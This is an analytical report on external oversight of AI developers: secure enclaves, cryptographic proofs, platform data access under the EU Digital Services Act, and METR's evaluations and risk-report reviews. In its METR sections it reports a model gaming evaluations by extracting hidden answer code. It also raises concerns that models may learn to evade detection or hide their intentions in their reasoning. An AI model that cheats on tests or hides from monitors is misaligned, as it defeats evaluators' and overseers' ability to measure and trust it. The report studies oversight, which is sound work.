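More recent evidence is patchy but not encouraging. Most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached returned no probabilities, and the APIs that Abraham and Bucknall examined did not disclose their routing. Government testers sometimes get more access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave AISI non-public access in 2025 that included "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse requests. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that some evaluators work directly with weights, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

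### Extended APIs and supervised rooms

Three designs would give outsiders more than an ordinary API does. They differ in who controls the evaluation and what each side risks:

| | Extended API | Secure room | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants entry | The developer | The developer | The developer and the evaluator, who each approve the code |
| Who sees the queries | The developer | The developer's supervisors, and anyone who reads the logs | Only the evaluator, if the protections hold |
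| Who can switch it off | The developer | The developer | Whoever hosts the enclave |
| What can leak | Test questions; details of the model's architecture; answers that a rival could use as training data | Test questions; whatever visitors remember or carry out | Data that escapes through flawed code, timing signals or a physical attack on the chip |

An extended API works like a customer account with more functions. The researcher applies, usually with a description of the planned work, and the developer decides whether to grant access. The developer's servers then process each request and return the result. In the simplest version, the researcher gets output probabilities or can fine-tune the model. In a deeper version, the researcher sends code that runs on the servers holding the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, use the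 term "de facto white-box" for access that lets evaluators run any process on a model indirectly but not copy its parameters. For instance, an evaluator could train a classifier on the model's activations and receive only the classifier's accuracy.

Two researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager disagreed about how much a research interface could hide. One thought some tools could map where a model handles a piece of information without showing the underlying numbers. The other expected any such tool to reveal a good deal about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's components.

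Evaluators who write code for a model they cannot see also need something to practise on. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a proposal from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, in which the developer supplies a mock model and mock data. The auditor uses these to write the audit code, the developer runs it on the real system, and the auditor downloads the results. This protects the weights, but the developer receives the whole audit before running it.

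A developer might also offer a slightly different model through a research API than through its public one. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore advise anyone testing the safety of a released product to use the public interface. Statistical tests for model substitution would catch only some of the differences.

To provide a secure room, the developer would set up a terminal on its premises with access to the model's weights but not to the internet. Vetted evaluators would sign confidentiality agreements, work under supervision and leave with only the results that the developer had cleared. They could also read confidential documents there. Harrington and Vermeulen see a place for on-site access in audits that need internal data and documents, possibly limited to certified auditors.

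A secure room makes the weights harder to steal, but it also lets a supervisor see the evaluators' notes and false starts as well as their questions. Tlaie and Farrell describe on-site evaluation as the preferred format but currently unfeasible. They concentrate on remote evaluation, which they would protect with technical, physical and legal safeguards.

### How an enclave works

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models examined. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, is meant to keep the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator.

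The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it for signatures. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.

Attestation is the chip's signed statement of what is running inside. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. The chip signs the hashes, and anyone can check the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a format in which the signed statement also covers data that users supply, which could include a fingerprint of the weights. Each party sends a fresh random number that the statement must contain, so nobody can pass off an old statement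 as new.

A matching hash means little unless the parties know what software produced it. Trask and colleagues therefore want the source code to be public and the build process to produce the same program every time. Anyone could then rebuild the software and compare hashes, and one honest person who published a mismatch would reveal that the software had been swapped. The chip's lowest-level software remains closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

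An evaluation would then run as follows:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any scoring code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The host can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Both request an attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions first.
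5. Both upload their material to the enclave.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code. Either may black out secret passages if a program confirms that these call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the results to whomever the parties agreed on.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tried an early version in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds that the enclave issued certificates proving it had run only the code both sides approved. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and computing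 the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the evaluation. The evaluator could see the model's entire architecture, which developers would want to hide for a commercial model.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial in August 2026 with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators could not see the weights and that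 Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

The evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. Gemini runs on proprietary code that the team could not easily replace with open-source functions, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so Google was the developer, cloud provider and verifier in the same test. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose these weaknesses and say that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup.

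Evaluators in the trial could only send prompts and receive answers, as they would have through an API, but with the advantage that Google did not get the questions. The technical report does not give the model's scores. An enclave could also run white-box tests, but only if the developer approved the code for them.

### Speed, size and physical security

Enclaves slow a model down, but not enough to rule out audits. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% throughput loss on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss shrank when the chips processed more text at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that responses took about 21% longer with one model and 27–30% longer with another.

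Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1–3% with careful configuration and by 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. An evaluator who runs tests overnight could tolerate even a 40% loss.

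Model size is a harder limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current enclaves are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The Gemini trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 such chips, with encrypted connections between them. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model.

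Current enclaves also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. If the enclave runs in the developer's own data centre, the developer's staff have that access. The workshop participants discussed enclosures that would prevent tampering or at least record it.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced an answer without relying on special hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. It then computes a proof that those weights produced a given answer from the prompt. Broadly, the proof system turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and checks them at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The overseer can verify the proof without learning anything else about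 the weights.

If the overseer's earlier safety tests used the same commitment, the proof would also show that the public was getting the tested model. The proof would not hide an evaluator's prompts from the developer, who needs them to run the model.

The main obstacle has been cost, and some published figures make it look worse than it is. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a system called zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The estimate counts 803 seconds for every token. But *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives zkLLM's time for a whole text of 2,048 tokens as under 15 minutes, which suggests that the 803 seconds covers all of them:

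803 seconds / 2,048 tokens ≈ 0.39 seconds per token

The developer could wait until the reply was finished and prove it in a single pass, which would take minutes.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter to prove each token, while a system called FlashProve takes 0.56. At that rate, FlashProve would need about 17 seconds to prove 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token. Part of the improvement comes from better chips, and FlashProve's figure is for texts of only 1,024 tokens. Sable is about as fast as FlashProve on a 32-billion-parameter model but does not yet hide the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is intended for commercial APIs, reports that an ordinary laptop processor checked a proof in about 10 milliseconds, though the proof was for a small reference calculation.

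In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still rated such proofs as needing research and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. Based on the newer figures, proving every answer would still take a lot of computation, but an overseer could reasonably ask for proofs of a random sample. The developer would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the overseer picked.

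Another method requires less computation. It commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and later reveals only a few of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. However, each proof discloses some activations and weights and covers only part of the calculation. Anthropic has publicly pledged to build a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a particular set of weights.

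### Who selects the researchers

These designs don't determine who gets access. Harrington and Vermeulen used public documents and interviews to study the access programmes of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The developers chose the participants, often after asking for a research plan, and could favour work that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. OpenAI and Cohere listed the topics they were most interested in. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite Longpre and colleagues, who had earlier found a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were skewed towards English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and the UK, and it later recruited more widely.

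Harrington and Vermeulen propose that an independent body vet researchers, distribute subsidised API credits and authorise access to models, data and documents. This body could be a public agency or an industry-funded organisation. They also describe a weaker proposal by Liang and colleagues for a review board that would make recommendations but leave the decision to the developer.

A voluntary scheme would probably not be enough, because AISI had struggled to get the pre-release access that developers had promised. One possible legal model is Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act. It lets researchers request data from very large online platforms, which can refuse only if they do not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Even with such a duty, the company would still run the data portal, and company-run portals have often failed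 researchers.

An independent body would remove the developer's most obvious conflict of interest, but it would also be an intermediary and could refuse or delay requests. Bucknall and Trager warn that such a shared organisation could breach competition law or strengthen the leading companies. Harrington and Vermeulen argue convincingly that developers' selection is opaque, but they do not test whether independent selection would uncover more problems.

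### What the developer still decides

An enclave can stop a developer from seeing an evaluator's questions, which no contract can guarantee. But the developer can still refuse an evaluation, and because both sides must approve the code, it can veto each new kind of test. Evaluations can also be slow to start. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main bottleneck. An enclave also doesn't prevent the developer from restricting publication by contract.

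The developer also chooses which weights to load, and it could load a more cautious version of its model than the one customers get. The attestation would correctly identify the software and weights in the enclave, but it would not show the evaluator that customers get a different version. To find out, the evaluator would need attestations or proofs from the servers that handle public requests.

Regulators could take some of these decisions away from developers. They could require a developer to publish fingerprints of the weights it deploys and to load the same weights for testing. Attestation would then let the evaluator detect a breach. Regulators could also appoint someone to settle disputes over an evaluator's code. The evaluator or a neutral third party could host the enclave, so that the developer could not switch it off during a test.

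## Portals and data rooms run by the company under scrutiny

Few outsiders have worked inside an AI developer's tools long enough to learn what goes wrong there. Social media researchers have years of such experience with platforms, and the newspapers suing OpenAI have gained some since 2024. In both cases, the overseers had to rely on a dataset or computer that the company supplied, either voluntarily (Facebook) or for a lawsuit (OpenAI). The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest online platforms to share data with researchers.

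### Facebook's missing users

Social Science One, a consortium that began in 2018, gave academics Facebook data on elections and democracy. Engadget reported that Facebook had promised the researchers transparency and access to all user interactions. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2022) describes the dataset Facebook supplied, a table of about ten trillion cells. The table gave the number of views, clicks, shares, comments and reactions for every web address that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017. It also recorded users' country, age, gender and political leaning.

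Researchers worked with this data for about two years. Then Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that it did not match figures on top posts that Facebook had released in August 2021, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook had left out every US user without a detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country.

Facebook admitted the error on 10 September 2021, in a monthly call with about three dozen researchers. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, quoting the Washington Post, reports that the flawed data affected the findings of an unknown number of academic papers. Facebook apologised, blamed a technical error, and said that the data for other countries was sound and that a correction could take weeks.

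A gap like this does more damage than a small sample would. Suppose false stories make up 10% of the links that politically engaged people see and 2% of the links that everyone else sees, and that both groups see the same number of links. The true share is 6%, but the dataset would show 10% because it covers only the politically engaged half of the population. More data about that half would not correct the error, and nothing in the table would look wrong.

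Giglietto could catch the error only because Facebook had published other figures about the same activity. Fairness auditors also need a second source to catch errors. Outside researchers at New York University also found that posts from around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had disappeared from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking posts, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool*.

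According to Input, researchers told Facebook they had lost months of work, and one said doctoral degrees were at risk. The group behind the *Addendum* had already published results from the table. To find out how much the error affected those results, the group accepted an invitation from Facebook's academic partnerships team, so the recheck also depended on the company's help. Cody Buntain, another researcher, concluded in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that researchers "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

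Facebook often cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission as a reason for its caution about sharing data. The FTC wrote back that the settlement allowed the company to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Privacy also does not explain the missing users, because Facebook had not meant to exclude them.

Researchers' access has since worsened. According to *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), Meta has withdrawn CrowdTangle, X charges heavily for its API, and TikTok's research API is incomplete and buggy.

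### Searching OpenAI's records

A court can give an overseer more leverage than a research partnership does. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their articles without permission. OpenAI set up virtual machines on which the publishers' lawyers and experts could search its training data for those articles.

In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. They said OpenAI engineers had erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, which the newspapers needed to tell where OpenAI had used their articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had requested the configuration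 change that caused the problem, that the drive was meant only for temporary storage, and that no files had been lost.

Whichever account is right, the newspapers had to keep their working notes on a machine that engineers at OpenAI, the defendant, could reconfigure. An independent host, or a backup that OpenAI could not alter, would have prevented the loss.

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to test whether it reproduces their articles for users. OpenAI objected even to storing the logs for this purpose, but in June 2025 District Judge Sidney Stein told it to keep preserving them, Law360 reported. The dispute then turned to a sample of 20 million conversations, compared with the "tens of billions" of records at issue, according to Munene's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded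 business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the newspapers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer in November 2025 and ordered the company to produce the whole sample. Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

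The whole sample lets the newspapers estimate how often ChatGPT copies. If they found 2,000 conversations with copied text, for instance, the rate would be

2,000 / 20,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

At that rate, about two million of 20 billion similar conversations would contain copied text. Chance alone would move the estimate by only about 4% either way.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the newspapers would have depended on its search. If the search matched only exact wording and missed 800 conversations in which ChatGPT had lightly reworded an article, the newspapers would have received the other 1,200 and had no way to find the missing ones. This could have mattered a great deal, because they allege that ChatGPT produces near-verbatim summaries as well as exact copies.

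OpenAI objected mainly on the grounds of its users' privacy, but also disputed that the data was relevant. Wang answered that OpenAI had not shown why its own removal of identifying details, together with the court's orders, would not protect users. When OpenAI asked for reconsideration, Wang found that it had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

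These rulings leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. It holds the logs, so the newspapers rely on it to draw the sample properly, and it edits every conversation before they read it. Software that removes personal details could also remove names from a copied news article, making the copying harder to recognise. A neutral expert could check a few of the unedited conversations for this problem.

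In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that Wang postponed a decision on the newspapers' request for sanctions. The older logs matter because a low rate of copying in later ones might be due entirely to the filter.

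### Asking a platform for public data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. They apply directly to the company for publicly visible data, such as public posts, under Article 40(12), and to a national regulator for internal data under Article 40(4). In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and threats to elections.

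X, formerly Twitter, showed how a company can hinder researchers' applications for data when it assesses them itself. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, of which €40 million was for restricting researchers' access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses a partly redacted copy of the decision, released by a US congressional committee. For five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It named only three employees who worked on them, all part-time. They sometimes took more than a month to reply, while X gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions.

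X turned down applicants from outside the EU, citing data protection. It also argued that a study had to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission rejected both positions. It found that the law does not limit where researchers live, that X is responsible for transferring data lawfully, and that a study of elections worldwide can help explain risks to European elections. X's privacy argument was also hard to reconcile with its sale of the same data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

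The decision also covers scraping, the use of software to collect pages from a website. X's terms of service prohibited scraping, and the Commission found that such a ban directly contradicts Article 40(12). Scraping lets researchers check whether the data from a company's API matches what users see. But X can identify and block scrapers, who then have to show that they qualify.

Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, whose attempts to get data from X had failed, so the article is not a neutral account. But its figures come from the Commission's decision, which drew on X's internal documents and on more than 20 researchers and experts.

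X has since promised free access, faster screening and an end to the contractual ban on scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 even though the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, partly because of its audit measures. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The US government has said it will support a legal challenge to the fine, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

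A high acceptance rate can make a portal look better than it is, because approved researchers may still receive poor data. A tracker based on researchers' own reports shows TikTok approving about three quarters of applications and X rejecting about three quarters, according to Axel Bruns, a media researcher. Yet in October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the companies' procedures and tools left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

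### Asking for internal data

The procedure for internal data puts a public body between the researcher and the company. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that enforces the Act nationally. A request passes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU-wide portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base.
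2. If the researcher's own coordinator receives the application, it makes an initial assessment and forwards it. Its opinion is not binding.
3. The coordinator where the platform is based decides whether the application meets the legal conditions.
4. If it does, that coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. Under the Act, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes on grounds of missing data, security or confidentiality. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
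6. Once any dispute is settled, the two sides sign their agreements and the researcher gets access, which the coordinator can withdraw later.

The Irish law firm Matheson adds mediation as a step in this sequence. It also notes that a platform may have to challenge the reasoned request quickly, through the appeal routes in Irish law, if it thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing.

Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases because most of the large platforms have their EU base there. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to protect the data. They may request only the data they need, their work must concern systemic risks in the EU, and they must publish the results free of charge.

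Goanta and Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and political livestreams on TikTok affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply, and for internal data such as user reports and the guidelines for enforcing community standards. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions.

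The researchers could not prove their status because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts, even though all of them worked at Dutch universities and two had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. More substantially, they had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they wanted, or shown that they could keep the data secure. Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves, and say that researchers should treat an application as a legal case and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

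The request failed before reaching TikTok, so TikTok did not have to object. By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). As of mid-September they had approved none, according to a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). So after almost a year, platforms' use of their right to object was still untested.

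Platforms had already argued, while the rules were being negotiated, that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Weller points out that the same companies regularly sell data. This is a good answer for public posts, but a weaker one for user reports or private interactions. Goanta and Iamnitchi, despite their rejection, also think such data needs strict safeguards.

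The procedure now matters directly for AI oversight because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Digital Services Act gives newly listed services four months to comply, so OpenAI's duties start in December 2026. Researchers could then ask for internal data about ChatGPT without suing. A breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

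### What the operator controls

A company that runs a portal controls several things that affect the result, and an overseer can ask for a different safeguard against each:

| What the operator controls | What the overseer can ask for | When the safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Totals to compare with another source | No other source covers the same data |
| Sampling | A full list of records, from which the overseer draws at random | The operator leaves records off the list |
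| Search tools | A random batch of the records that a search did not return | The operator keeps these closed on privacy grounds |
| Uptime | Backups the operator cannot alter, and extra time after an outage | The operator forbids copies on security grounds |
| Sight of the questions | A neutral host, or a secure enclave | The overseer has to explain its purpose to get access |

Completeness is hardest to check for the data that Article 40(4) was meant to open. Giglietto could compare Facebook's table with public figures, but researchers may use Article 40(4) only for data they cannot get elsewhere. They also have to guess what the company holds. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help them, but Weller calls the existing ones highly superficial. A coordinator could check the delivered files against an internal record count, but that count would also come from the company.

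Companies usually learn what overseers are looking for before the work begins. X questioned applicants about their projects, and some platforms ask on their forms for much more than Article 40 requires, according to Bruns. The newspapers ran their searches on machines that OpenAI administered, so its engineers could in principle have seen the search terms. An enclave could hide individual queries, but a researcher who asks for data on political livestreams has already revealed the subject of the study. If the study concerns the platform's current practice, the company has months to change it before the researchers see any data.

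## Agreements that set what evaluators receive and may publish

A private evaluator who wants to test a language model before its release has to negotiate with the developer, whereas a researcher who wants data from a social media platform can at least apply to an EU regulator. The negotiation usually results in a confidentiality agreement that sets what the evaluator receives and what it may publish.

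Much of what outsiders know about these agreements comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR lists 15 evaluations published between March 2023 and September 2026, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and usage credits.

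### From invitation to publication

An evaluation before release typically goes through these steps:

1. The developer invites an evaluator, and the two agree on what to test.
2. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement.
3. The developer opens an API to one or more versions of the model, sometimes including one with fewer safeguards.
4. The evaluator runs its tests in the days or weeks left before release.
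5. The developer answers a questionnaire about things the evaluator cannot test, such as how it trained the model.
6. The evaluator drafts a report, and the developer reviews it.
7. The evaluator publishes the report, and the developer often summarises it in the model's system card, a document that accompanies the release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators may use their results for non-commercial research if they leave out OpenAI's confidential information and submit the work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, any findings evaluators made using them, and the terms of the contract.

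The contract defines an unreleased model as any version or snapshot that the public cannot use on the date the evaluator wants to publish. Once the main model is on sale, the definition no longer covers that version. But developers don't normally sell a version without safeguards, so an evaluator would still need permission to publish results from one. Those results may be the most important, because they show what someone could do with the model after getting past its safeguards. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model will probably be out of date by then.

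OpenAI says it reviews reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. An accuracy check can catch mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute findings it dislikes.

Confidentiality also affects how evaluators work with each other. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work.

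### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. According to METR, OpenAI supplied:

- API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, without safeguards
- API access to the model's raw reasoning text
- a guide for outside testers to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as a coding agent
- updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for an earlier risk assessment

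METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

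| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, basing this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

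METR's report opens with a note that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". In a footnote, METR explains that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR changed no conclusions because of the review, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

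That right could have covered some of the most useful parts of the report. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company. METR found this reassuring, since a company that catches such behaviour would probably also catch something worse. But METR added that if future models appeared to misbehave less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators could not rule this out with ordinary tests before release. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

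### Disputes over testing time

In April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple agent software. It expected that the model would have performed better with more work. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut some safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

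Automation saves time on existing tests, but it helps much less when a model behaves in a way the test designers did not anticipate, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated. Someone then has to work out what happened, repair the tasks and run them again.

A rushed evaluation is also likely to err in the developer's favour. Evaluators with little time to find the best tools and prompts tend to underestimate what a model can do, while users can keep experimenting for months after release. Such results are therefore best treated as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

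### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In these reviews, METR mainly checks the company's reasoning and evidence. Anthropic published the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy.

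| Review published | Subject | What METR saw beyond the public report | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, an internal review, test data, answers to questions | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five withheld passages and other materials | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak |
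| May 2026 | Automated research with Opus 4.6 | Other nonpublic materials | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend | The internal version of the report | Best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

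The pilot shows in the most detail how a review works. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft with a small team. METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR had first used such a checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

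When asked whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning text, Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer with only the public version could not have prompted that correction.

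METR had less success in checking the answers independently. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic openly called for volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was not substantially different. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into each new model.

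Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to redact, which covered technical details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their data. METR agreed that competitors could benefit from these details and judged the redactions reasonable. Only the redacted details about differences between models, including the computing estimates, were material to METR's assessment of the report's claims. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR. Anthropic then checked METR's own review before publication and changed nothing.

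In its two reviews in spring 2026, METR relied heavily on evidence from outside the reports. In March, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. In May, METR (2026) wrote that, judging from Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. A reviewer working before release would have had little or none of this evidence.

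*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was the most critical of the misalignment reviews. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

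Readers of the public report could not have reached that judgement themselves, and they still cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback.

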